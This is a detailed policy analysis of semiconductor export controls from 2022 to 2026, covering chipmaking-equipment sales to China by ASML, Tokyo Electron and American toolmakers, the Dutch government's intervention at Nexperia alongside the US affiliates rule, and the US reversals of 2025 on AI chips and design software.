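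The American demand had also changed. Biden's officials asked for limits on servicing, which the Dutch could have imposed quietly through their own licences. The MATCH Act covers new machines, components and servicing, sets a public deadline and threatens to replace Dutch law with American law. Even a government that fully trusted Washington might have objected to that. European officials had also publicly opposed the American rule on AI chips in January 2025, before Trump took office, so they were already willing to complain about such measures.

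The gaps that the bill would close predate the dispute. The gap in servicing dates from 2022. The gap in restrictions on particular factories widened in December 2024, and although the allies narrowed parts of it in 2025, the administration did not publicly ask them to close the rest. Congress then took up the problem that the executive branch had left alone. This explains the dispute without a collapse of trust in 2025, but it does not rule one out, because governments seldom announce that they no longer trust an ally.

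The Dutch response to a deadline would reveal more about their position than their speeches do. The MATCH Act would let an ally keep its own licensing system by adopting matching controls, an option similar to the one the Dutch took for two lithography models in September 2024. This time, however, Dutch officials would have to refuse nearly every Chinese application. If the Dutch government accepted those terms to keep American law from applying, its objection to being dictated to would prove to have been mostly about form. If it refused and ASML had to choose between the two governments' orders, the dispute would also be about China policy.

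## Toolmakers' sales to China, 2022 to 2026

Chinese factories kept buying chipmaking machines while governments argued over which ones to ban. The five largest toolmakers earned $38 billion in China in 2024, which was 39 percent of their revenue. ASML's sales there fell in 2025 and Tokyo Electron's fell in the year to March 2026, so there is no sign in the totals that allied firms profited from looser controls in 2025. But the totals are of little use for identifying who bought the machines or which models they bought.

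### The Select Committee's data

The best information on buyers comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China. Over eleven months the committee collected sales figures from all five companies for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It did not look for illegal activity and alleged none.

The $38 billion was 66 percent more than in 2022, when China provided about a quarter of the five firms' revenue. The committee's press release, *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), gives China's share of each firm's revenue in 2024: 44 percent at Tokyo Electron, 42 at Lam Research, 41 at KLA, and 36 at both ASML and Applied Materials. State-owned companies accounted for all the growth. Their spending rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, while spending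 by other buyers in China fell slightly.

These years do not line up exactly. Tokyo Electron's fiscal year 2024 ended in March 2024, nine months before the American rule of December 2024. The committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates, so currency swings do not affect the trend, but its dollar amounts differ from those in other accounts.

Some toolmakers told the committee that sales to China had jumped because customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, so the toolmakers filled Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. If so, part of the growth came from a backlog that would run out, and sales to China were likely to fall eventually whatever governments did.

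### Sales to restricted buyers

The committee called a buyer "restricted" if it was on any of three American lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment in companies tied to China's military, and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. Known affiliates of listed companies counted too. Only the Entity List controls exports, and it generally did not apply to ASML or Tokyo Electron when they shipped from their home countries, so the label does not mean that a sale was illegal or even needed a licence.

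Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to companies that were already restricted at the time fell by 56 percent, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to such companies more than tripled, to $2.98 billion for ASML and $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron. These figures imply that the American firms sold more to restricted buyers than the two allied firms did in 2022, but less than a fifth as much in 2024. A footnote in the committee's report instead gives American growth of 16 percent for what appears to be the same measure. The committee probably confused this measure with a second one it used.

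Part of the allied increase comes from the way the committee counted. When Washington puts a company on a list, all of ASML's later sales to that company count as restricted, even if the company orders no more than before. The memory chip maker YMTC entered the count this way in December 2022. The second measure avoids this problem by counting only sales to a fixed group of buyers, those restricted as of February 2025. Sales to this group still more than doubled between 2022 and 2024 at the four toolmakers with comparable data.

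American firms shared in that growth. In 2024 the fixed group provided 20 percent of worldwide revenue at Lam and KLA combined, and 19 percent at ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. Sales to companies that Washington had already restricted made up 2 percent of revenue for the American pair and 9 percent for the allied pair.

Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's revenue from Chinese companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its revenue from the fixed group rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that newer factories took over from the restricted ones. It names SwaySure, a factory it links to Huawei, among the companies that Washington listed only in December 2024.

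American toolmakers could also still sell legally to companies on the Entity List if BIS granted a licence. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker, which the committee does not name, requested 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. BIS approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 requests. The committee thought this equipment was very unlikely to be advanced. American firms kept far less of the business than ASML and Tokyo Electron did.

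In the committee's partial figures for 2025, which run to March or April, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted buyers were slightly below the 2024 level but above the 2022 level. Washington had just restricted several of their large customers, so unchanged sales to the same companies would have raised the figure. The committee thought the decline might reflect a pause while the firms adjusted to the new listings, sales postponed until later in the year, or a lasting slowdown.

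ASML's quarterly results are consistent with a postponement, at least for its Chinese sales as a whole. China provided 24 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025. China's share of ASML's machine sales then rose from 27 percent in the second quarter, according to TrendForce, to 42 percent in the third. That was still below the 47 percent of a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*. The committee's data end before this recovery, so they do not show whether restricted companies took part in it.

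### Why ASML's percentages mislead

ASML's revenue from China fell in 2025, but press reports often give figures that suggest it grew. Caixin Global (2026), for example, puts China's share of ASML's revenue at 36 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. Multiplying those shares by ASML's total sales gives €10.2 billion for 2024 and €10.8 billion for 2025.

The two percentages measure different things. The 36 percent is a share of total sales, while the 33 percent is a share of machine sales, which leave out servicing and upgrades. The figure for machine sales in 2024 was 41 percent, as Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* correctly reports. The accounts of ASML (2025) give the amounts needed for a like-for-like comparison:

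| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | €27.6 billion | €28.3 billion | €32.7 billion |
| Sales in China | €7.3 billion | €10.2 billion | €9.5 billion |
| China's share of total sales | 26% | 36% | 29% |

ASML's sales in China fell by 6.6 percent in 2025, but China's share of the company's total sales fell by seven percentage points, or about a fifth. Most of the drop in share came from growth elsewhere. If sales outside China had stayed at their 2024 level, China's share would have been between 34 and 35 percent. Sales in Taiwan almost doubled, to €8.3 billion, and sales in South Korea rose by 27 percent, as chipmakers there expanded to meet demand for AI.

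The forecast for 2026 can be misleading in the same way. ASML expects China's share to fall again, to about 20 percent of total sales. But AI demand has kept raising the total, which reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026). ASML now forecasts €44 billion to €45 billion for the year, according to AiSeek's *ASML’s third-quarter sales hit a record €11.7 billion, up 55%* (2026). Twenty percent of that is about €9 billion, so sales to China would be only 5 to 8 percent lower than in 2025, although China's share would have fallen by almost a third.

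ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had expected a larger fall. In October 2025 he said Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026 (Free Malaysia Today, *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026*, 2025). A year later he told investors that Chinese demand remained strong and that new factories would support it in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026).

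### What ASML sold in China

ASML does not publish its 2025 sales to China by type of machine, but we can estimate a minimum for immersion DUV from its accounts. China accounted for 33 percent of machine sales, or about €8.1 billion, none of it for EUV machines. Worldwide, ASML sold €0.8 billion of inspection and measuring machines and €1.7 billion of dry DUV machines, an older type that the Dutch control list does not cover. Even if all of these had gone to China, factories there would still have bought at least €5.4 billion of immersion machines, more than half of ASML's immersion sales worldwide.

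Almost all the models that ASML still makes have needed a Dutch licence since September 2024, so Dutch officials must have approved most of these exports. The licence requirement for immersion machines was therefore far from a ban in 2025. The approvals do not show that officials had become more lenient, because China took an even larger share in 2024, when it received 70 percent of ASML's immersion machines by number, according to the committee. The same calculation for 2024 gives a minimum of about €5 billion. Together, the two minimums are consistent with IO+'s report that Chinese manufacturers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

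According to the committee's figures, Chinese orders for two of ASML's newest immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, dropped to zero in 2024 because of the Dutch export controls, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Chinese factories had moved to the best machine they could still get, and it probably made up most of ASML's immersion sales to them in 2025 as well.

The fall in ASML's Chinese sales probably owed little to export controls. Its worldwide sales of dry machines, which are not controlled, fell by 45 percent, or €1.4 billion, in 2025, and China had bought 64 percent of these machines in 2024. Worldwide sales of immersion machines, which are controlled, rose by 7 percent. Chinese factories most likely bought fewer dry machines because they needed fewer. Even so, ASML's *Financial performance* describes its Chinese DUV business as stronger than anticipated.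 In April 2025 the company had expected China to provide a little over 25 percent of that year's machine sales.

Subtracting machine sales from total Chinese sales in ASML's accounts leaves about €1.3 billion for servicing and upgrades in 2024 and €1.4 billion in 2025, close to the usual estimates of what a servicing ban would cost the company. Rounding in the published percentages could move either figure by about €0.1 billion, so servicing revenue may not have grown. But the 2025 figure should have been clearly lower if the Dutch government had refused a large share of the servicing licences that came up for renewal at the end of 2024.

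### Tokyo Electron and its American rivals

Tokyo Electron's sales to China rose over two years, although China's share of its revenue fell. In the year to March 2024, the share was 44 percent, and the committee's figures imply sales to China of about ¥810 billion. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026) gives a share of 34.1 percent for the year to March 2026, on total revenue of ¥2,443.5 billion, which works out to about ¥830 billion in sales to China.

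Tokyo Electron's sales to China were higher in the intervening year, which ended in March 2025. China's share of the company's sales stayed above 40 percent until January to March 2025, when it fell 8.4 points to 34.3 percent, according to AllMind's transcript of the company's call with investors, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. These shares imply sales to China of at least about ¥930 billion for the year, so sales fell by at least a tenth in the following year.

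Explanations for the fall differ. TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025) links the drop in Chinese orders to American export controls. Envalith's summary of Tokyo Electron's annual results mentions a pause in Chinese capital spending. Kokusai Electric, a smaller Japanese toolmaker, also had lower sales that year. Quartr's *Kokusai Electric (6525) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) attributes this partly to Chinese orders for memory-chip equipment returning to normal, which also suggests that demand was falling after an unusually busy period. The decline was not steady. Tokyo Electron still saw strong Chinese demand in the half-year to September 2025, according to Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025). Japan's new item controls had been in force since May, so they did not cause an immediate collapse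 in orders.

Among the allied firms, only Tokyo Electron could have taken business from American ones on a large scale in 2025, since ASML has no American rival in lithography. But Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales were falling, so it gained market share only if those of Lam and Applied Materials fell faster over the same months. Tokyo Electron's results alone do not show whether they did, and a gain in share remains unproven.

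Import statistics by country would be a poor substitute for company figures. The committee notes that subsidiaries of American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers also build machines in places such as Malaysia and South Korea. A rise in Chinese imports from Malaysia could therefore reflect higher sales by an American firm, and a fall in imports from the United States could mean only that a company had moved production.

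Market shares could also stay the same while customers switch suppliers. If SMIC moved an order for etching machines from Lam to Tokyo Electron, and a car-chip factory moved an equal order from Tokyo Electron to Lam, neither toolmaker's total sales would change, but the American restriction on SMIC would have lost some of its effect.

### What slippage would look like

ASML's total sales to China fell, and nothing in its accounts suggests that it resumed selling the barred immersion models there, though the accounts do not list models by country. Renewed Chinese purchases of those models, which fell to zero in 2024, would be the clearest sign in sales data that Dutch controls had loosened. A jump in total sales would be weaker evidence, because it could come from dry machines, which never needed a licence.

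For Japan, a warning sign would be a rise in Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted buyers while Lam's and Applied Materials' sales to them fell. This would show weaker alignment only if Japan had begun to allow sales it used to stop, and Japan had never barred most of these sales. Japan could have done so, because the committee writes that both allies restrict certain tools by end user, but it does not name the tools or the buyers.

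Sales can also fall for reasons other than tight controls. The committee believes that China has been stockpiling lithography machines just below the level that the controls cover, and factories that bought extra machines in 2023 and 2024 would need fewer in 2025. In October 2025, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, dismissed concerns about stockpiling, according to Parameter, though he had a commercial reason to do so. Chinese toolmakers were also replacing some imports. The committee cites estimates that their share of the home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023. ASML counts sales by the location of the customer's factory, so its China figures include any machines that foreign chipmakers bought for their plants there.

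The customers that Washington listed in December 2024 offer the most direct test of whether the listing pushed orders to the allied firms. All five toolmakers had counted SwaySure and two other newly listed companies among their top 30 customers in China. By April 2025, sales to restricted buyers had fallen slightly at ASML and Tokyo Electron, whereas such a shift should have raised them sharply.

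## The Dutch intervention at Nexperia and the US affiliates rule

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. A day earlier BIS had released the affiliates rule, which extended American export restrictions to companies like Nexperia. Because of the timing, commentators often treat the case as a test of how closely the Dutch follow Washington. The documents suggest that the American rule helped cause the trouble at the company, but they do not show that Washington asked for the Dutch order.

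### Nexperia and its owner

Nexperia makes transistors and other basic chips that operate headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). These legacy chips, so called because factories make them with older processes, have little in common with AI chips.

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them, according to the minister's letter to parliament of 19 November 2025, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). More than 70 percent of the chips pass through China, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026). Beijing could therefore stop most of Nexperia's output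 without acting against its European factories.

Nexperia was once part of the Dutch chipmaker NXP. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, acquired a majority in 2019. Because of this ownership, Britain made Nexperia sell a chip factory in Wales, and Germany excluded it from subsidies.

In late 2023 Nexperia asked the Dutch economics ministry for help easing these security worries. Its European managers wanted an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech and ran Nexperia, rejected the plans. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List on 2 December 2024, the day it announced its new equipment controls.

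### How the affiliates rule worked

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions covered a listed company's foreign branches but not companies legally distinct from it, as DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains. Once listed, Wingtech needed a licence to receive American goods, but its Dutch subsidiary, Nexperia, could go on buying them.

The affiliates rule replaced this standard with an ownership test. A foreign company came under the restrictions if listed organisations owned 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The test counted owners on the Entity List, a list of military end users and parts of the American sanctions list, according to Reed Smith's *BIS adopts 50% rule to cover affiliates of listed entities*.

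Suppose one company on the Entity List owns 30 percent of a Dutch chipmaker and another owns 20 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the chipmaker comes under the restrictions without BIS naming it. If the two owners face different licence requirements, the stricter ones apply. If either owner then sells one percentage point, the total falls to 49 percent and the automatic restriction ends.

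Nexperia was a simpler case. Wingtech holds its stake through a Hong Kong subsidiary, Yuching, which is Nexperia's sole shareholder, and indirect ownership counts.

The affiliates rule restricted what a company could buy, not what it could sell, although Dutch News described the danger to Nexperia as losing access to the American market. Suppliers would have needed a licence to send Nexperia any goods, software or technology covered by American export law, and BIS's default is to refuse such licences for Wingtech. The exemption that protects Dutch toolmakers did not help Nexperia, because it covers equipment that companies ship from the Netherlands.

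A committee of American agencies could exempt a company from the rule if it posed no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owner, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German regulators scrutinize Nexperia transactions amid US export pressures* (2025) mentions a short transition period before the restrictions applied to subsidiaries like Nexperia.

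### From the June warning to the Dutch order

The Dutch knew about the rule almost four months before BIS released it. In early June 2025 the economics ministry warned Nexperia that the coming restrictions could seriously harm its business. On 12 June American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry that having the Chinese owner as chief executive was a problem. According to minutes quoted in a later court ruling, they said it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" for Nexperia to get an exemption. Orrick identifies the American side as BIS, while Dutch News identifies it as the bureau responsible for international security and nonproliferation.

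According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that Nexperia had promised the Dutch state it would change its governance because of the rule, and then failed to do so. From July the Dutch also talked to Beijing, because several of the possible solutions needed Chinese approval.

In September the ministry received more alarming reports that Zhang was moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled outside Nexperia. He also had advanced plans to close or shrink the European factories and research sites. According to court papers, Zhang had ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, though Nexperia needed only about a third of that amount.

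Events then moved quickly:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September | The ministry receives the first reports of the transfers |
| 25 September | Vincent Karremans, the economics minister, decides in principle to intervene |
| 29 September | BIS releases the affiliates rule |
| 30 September | Karremans issues his order and informs Britain, Germany, the United States and China |
| 2 October | An Amsterdam court provisionally suspends Zhang at the request of some Nexperia directors |
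| 4 October | China restricts exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites |
| 7 October | The court confirms the suspension and puts all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator |
| 12 October | The Dutch order becomes public |
| 1 November | The White House publishes terms of a deal with China |
| 10 November | The United States suspends the affiliates rule |
| 19 November | Karremans suspends his order |

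The Dutch dates come mainly from Karremans' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a timeline he sent to parliament on 2 December. Some accounts date China's measure later because it became widely known only in mid-October.

Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that lets the government keep essential goods available for an emergency. No minister had invoked it before. For up to a year, Nexperia could not move assets, technology or staff without his permission, and he could stop decisions that threatened its production or know-how. Ordinary production and exports could continue, and the state did not take ownership.

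Press and legal commentaries often overstate what the order did. Wikborg Rein's *Affiliates Rule Suspended as Dutch Nexperia Case Highlights Extraterritorial Impact* (2025), for example, attributes Zhang's suspension and the transfer of shareholder votes to it. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run, took both steps in a separate case.

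### China's restrictions and the two suspensions

In Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans' *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), a set of written answers to parliament, the minister described China's measure as a licence requirement covering every product from Nexperia's Chinese sites, though most reports called it an export ban. The difference meant little to customers at first because the procedure was unclear and slow. Chips ran short, and some companies had to stop production. Volvo and Volkswagen warned in late October that they might have to close factories.

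Karremans acknowledged that his order was part of the reason for the Chinese measure. Tan thinks Beijing was probably responding to the change in American policy. Both could be true, since the Dutch order and the American rule came a day apart and both concerned Nexperia.

Washington and Beijing then settled the immediate crisis. The US Treasury secretary announced the suspension of the affiliates rule in a television interview on 30 October, which somewhat surprised the law firm ArentFox Schiff because BIS had issued the rule. The suspension was to last a year. In return, China paused its new rare-earth controls and promised to allow exports of Nexperia's chips. On 4 November, its commerce ministry announced export exemptions for them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce announced export exemptions for goods produced by Nexperia*.

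The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks. Because of the transition period, its restrictions may never have fully applied to Nexperia.

Karremans suspended his order nine days after the American suspension began. He told parliament that China appeared to be approving exports and that a suspension would help the talks. He also saw no sign that the transfers were continuing, and the court's measures remained in place. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or know-how between its sites.

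Supplies did not return to normal. According to Tan, European carmakers found a way around the shortage only in January 2026. By then the company's Chinese divisions had split from those in Europe and Southeast Asia. In February the court found that this rift had severely disrupted production, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The court ordered an investigation into the company's management and kept Zhang suspended.

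### The rule and the company since then

The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, when the restrictions would have returned automatically. On 5 November BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended through 10 January 2027. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China also extended one of its own concessions, a pause in export controls on 16 American organisations, by two months.

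If the rule returns in January, it will probably apply to Nexperia again. The American test concerns ownership, and although the court took away most of Yuching's votes, it has stressed that Yuching still owns the shares. Nexperia would then need an exemption or a new majority owner. The court-appointed officials overseeing the company are looking for investors, though they may sell only a minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The rule would still apply to Nexperia if a sale left Wingtech with half the shares or more.

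Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025. It recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses that year on revenue of $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The rest of the company has been recovering. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports that its revenue reached $389 million in the third quarter of 2026. That is about three-quarters of the quarterly average for 2025. Nexperia's Chinese arm has been separating from the European factories, according to Li's *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (2026).

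Wingtech and Nexperia are suing each other. In Guangdong, Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.18 billion) from Nexperia and three of its executives under a Chinese law against helping to enforce foreign sanctions. It argues that the minister's order and the Amsterdam proceedings were discriminatory measures by a foreign state. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of setting up a rival supply chain, as Li reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). Stefan Tilger, Nexperia's interim chief executive, still thought in November that the company could reunite with its China operations, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

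### Washington's part in the Dutch decision

Wikborg Rein's lawyers interpret the order as an attempt to win Nexperia an exemption from the American rule, which would make the Netherlands an ally acting in step with Washington. The June minutes and the one-day gap support this interpretation, as does the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (19 November 2025), which lists an exemption among the goals of its talks with China "from day one".

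Karremans has consistently denied that the Americans played any part in his decision. In his first letter to parliament, dated 14 October, he wrote that he had acted without instructions from any country and without consulting one (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He later added that earlier talks with the Americans had mainly concerned Dutch worries about the rule's effect on Nexperia. In a debate on 4 December, Dassen, a member of parliament, found it almost unimaginable, after reading the court's account, that Washington had not been actively involved (Tweede Kamer, *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*).

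The government's timeline does not settle whether the US rule influenced the intervention. Karremans decided in principle to intervene four days before BIS released the rule, but his officials had known since June that it was coming. The timeline also comes from Karremans, whose conduct parliament was questioning.

The content of the order is better evidence. American officials wanted Nexperia to replace its chief executive, Zhang, but the order left him in his job. It stopped the company from moving assets and know-how, which is what a government would do if it believed the September reports. The court removed Zhang at the request of Nexperia's own directors.

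The claim that the Dutch were carrying out an American request therefore requires evidence that the government was also behind the court case. The state joined the case as an interested party to explain the order. Dassen also cited a letter from the state's lawyer that he thought contradicted the minister's denial of involvement. That is a reason for suspicion, but no published document shows that the government started the case.

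The court's findings support Karremans' explanation that he acted because of mismanagement. In October it found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia was properly run, and it confirmed that finding in February after hearing the parties again. The court did not rule on whether the minister's order was justified.

The mismanagement was linked to American policy, however. In February the court saw indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", dropped agreements with the ministry and restricted the powers of European managers. Van Gerven's *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (2025) also describes a chief executive who resisted changes that would have protected the company from the rule.

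Most likely, the prospect of the rule led Zhang to start moving Nexperia's assets out of Dutch reach, and the government intervened to stop him. The Dutch would also have welcomed an exemption, and the rule was why they informed Washington of the order on the day they issued it. But they had their own reason to act and would probably have acted on the September reports even if Washington had offered nothing.

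### Whether the US-China deal left the Dutch exposed

Tan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the US affiliates rule exposed Dutch industry to Chinese retaliation with no coordinated response, and that allies treated this way will eventually stop cooperating.

The Dutch certainly bore much of the burden, and they seem to have had little say in the settlement. According to Karremans' timeline, a White House fact sheet revealed on 1 November that the United States and China had been discussing Nexperia's deliveries. Almost three weeks later, his ministry was still checking reports about how China's exemptions would work.

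Still, the deal gave the Dutch much of what they wanted. They had been asking Washington to exempt Nexperia from the rule, and Washington suspended it for everyone. China also began to release the chips. Tan's complaint would be stronger if the Dutch had issued their order as a favour to the United States and the United States had then abandoned them, but the documents do not show that. The lasting damage was the split in the company, which came from a fight over who should run Nexperia. A trade deal between Washington and Beijing could not resolve that fight.

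### Ownership and older chips

The dispute was about who owned Nexperia, a maker of simple chips, and where it would produce them. It did not involve equipment for making advanced chips, and Washington was not asking the Dutch to adopt a new export control. The Dutch kept their equipment controls in place throughout.

Karremans objected to China's measure, writing that governments should use export controls to stop the spread of dangerous technology, and as precisely as possible. That principle could matter for equipment, and a Dutch minister could also use it to object to an American rule that restricts a maker of car chips because of who owns it.

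The affiliates rule is more directly connected to chipmaking machines. While it was in force, an American toolmaker needed a licence to supply a Chinese factory that was half owned by a company on the Entity List, even if the factory itself was not listed. Dutch and Japanese law had no such requirement. The rule therefore widened the gap between American and allied controls for six weeks in 2025, until Washington suspended the rule. The gap will widen again if the suspension ends in January 2027.

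## US reversals in 2025 and how observers judged US commitments

The affiliates rule was one of several export restrictions that Washington imposed in 2025 and then suspended or withdrew. That year it also cancelled a standing permission that two South Korean chipmakers relied on, then replaced part of it. Many observers predicted that allies would become less willing to follow American controls that might not last. By December 2026, most of their specific predictions had failed or gone untested. Washington had kept its main equipment controls, which were the ones it wanted allies to match, and no allied government appears to have refused a request on the ground that American policy was inconsistent.

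### The decisions in date order

| Date in 2025 | American decision |
|---|---|
| 9 April | BIS tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China |
| Late May | BIS requires licences for chip-design software going to China |
| 2 July | BIS withdraws the software requirement |
| 14 July | Nvidia says the government has assured it of licences for the H20 |
| August | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales |
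| 29 August | BIS announces the end of Samsung's and SK Hynix's standing permission to equip their Chinese factories |
| 10 November | BIS suspends the affiliates rule it issued in September |
| 8 December | Trump says Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government |
| Late December | BIS gives Samsung and SK Hynix one-year licences |

Engineers use design software to lay out and check a chip's circuits before a factory makes it. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that BIS imposed the licence requirement by letter on Cadence and Synopsys, two of the leading suppliers, shortly after the United States and China agreed a tariff truce in Geneva. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales to particular buyers, but these covered all of China. After further talks in London, Washington agreed to drop its recent "countermeasures" in return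 for Chinese rare earths. It withdrew the software letters and lifted restrictions on jet engines and ethane in the same week. *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025), published in an Australian think tank's outlet, The Strategist, notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lifting of chip restrictions "all part of a mosaic" in the negotiations.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US limits on sales to China. The chip is good at running large AI models but poorly suited to training them. According to Rhodium Group, BIS sent Nvidia its letter on the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. When the administration reversed the ban in July, officials said for the first time that they had always meant to use it as leverage in negotiations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the US had lifted the ban in exchange for rare-earth magnets,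 although Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. An ally asking whether Washington considered the H20 a security threat would have heard different answers from different officials.

The software, H20 and affiliates reversals returned American policy roughly to where it had stood in January 2025, apart from the 15 percent payment. The H200 decision went further, because American rules had barred that chip from China since before Trump took office. It also allowed sales to China of a class of chip that Japan, following the United States, had just begun to control. Japan's new entry for fast processors had been in force since May, and the H200 exceeds both of its thresholds. Japanese companies make few comparable chips, so the entry had little effect on them.

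The administration also held back new controls. OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China* summarises a late-July Financial Times report in which eight people, including current and former officials, said BIS had been told "in recent months" to avoid tough moves on China. The aim was to protect the trade talks and help Trump get a meeting with Xi Jinping. Some officials complained that the threat of another cut in rare-earth supplies had left the United States unable to act. The freeze was incomplete, since BIS later issued the affiliates rule and cancelled the Korean permissions.

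The United States both tightened and loosened its controls throughout 2025. Robert Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, notes that BIS also added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in March. One reversal was welcome in Europe. The administration dropped Biden's rule on AI chip exports, which the European Commission had publicly objected to in January.

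### Controls to keep and controls to trade

In July 2025 Rhodium Group distinguished "foundational" controls, which are meant to last and to hold back China's chip and AI development, from "transactional" ones, which Washington imposes to gain something in a negotiation. It put equipment controls in the first group and the design-software letters in the second, but was unsure where to put the H20.

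The prediction that equipment controls would remain in place followed from the administration's argument for selling the H20. Officials said that if Nvidia left the Chinese market, Huawei would have it to itself and would use the revenue to improve its chips. Rhodium called the resulting policy a "sliding scale": as Huawei's chips got better, Washington would let Nvidia sell better ones too. Biden's policy had been to set a fixed limit, whatever Chinese firms could make. But a sliding scale keeps Chinese customers buying American chips only while Huawei stays behind, and Huawei depends on the machines in SMIC's factories to make its chips. The administration therefore had a good reason to keep restricting equipment sales while allowing more chip sales. Nvidia, as Huawei's competitor, had the same interest.

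Rhodium expected ASML and Tokyo Electron to try to exploit the new policy by arguing that equipment controls helped the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC just as chip controls helped Huawei. It suspected the administration would keep the equipment controls anyway.

The forecast was right for 2025. According to HSF Kramer, the June agreement with China covered only measures that the two sides had introduced since April, which left the older equipment rules unchanged. In August, Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) observed that most restrictions on the best chips and on equipment were still in place. BIS made no substantive change to its equipment rules during the rest of the year. Suspending the affiliates rule freed some equipment sales, but only ones that BIS had restricted six weeks earlier. BIS could also have approved more licences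 without changing its rules, but no evidence of this has come out.

Rhodium's distinction is less useful for new controls. In July, Rhodium listed the draft affiliates rule and the unissued servicing rule among measures that fitted a policy of containing China. Washington then traded away the affiliates rule and never published the servicing rule. The way BIS imposes a control also doesn't indicate how long it will last. BIS imposed the H20 and software restrictions by letter, which made them easy to withdraw, but the affiliates rule was a published regulation and lasted only about a week longer than the software letters.

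This record gave the Netherlands and Japan little reason to fear that Washington would abandon the controls they had already matched and let American toolmakers take the business, but good reason to doubt that a new American restriction would last long enough for their parliaments and ministries to copy it. The 2023 controls took effect about six months after the January agreement in Japan and seven months after it in the Netherlands, whereas the design-software requirement lasted about five weeks.

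### The permissions for Samsung and SK Hynix

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory chip makers, both run factories in China. From October 2023 they had "validated end-user" status with no end date, which let suppliers ship American equipment to the approved factories without applying for a licence each time. According to The Strategist, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had threatened to revoke this status by July 2025. In August BIS announced that it would end on 31 December. BIS said it would license what the existing factories needed to keep operating but did not intend to approve expansion or upgrades. The companies then received licences for 2026.

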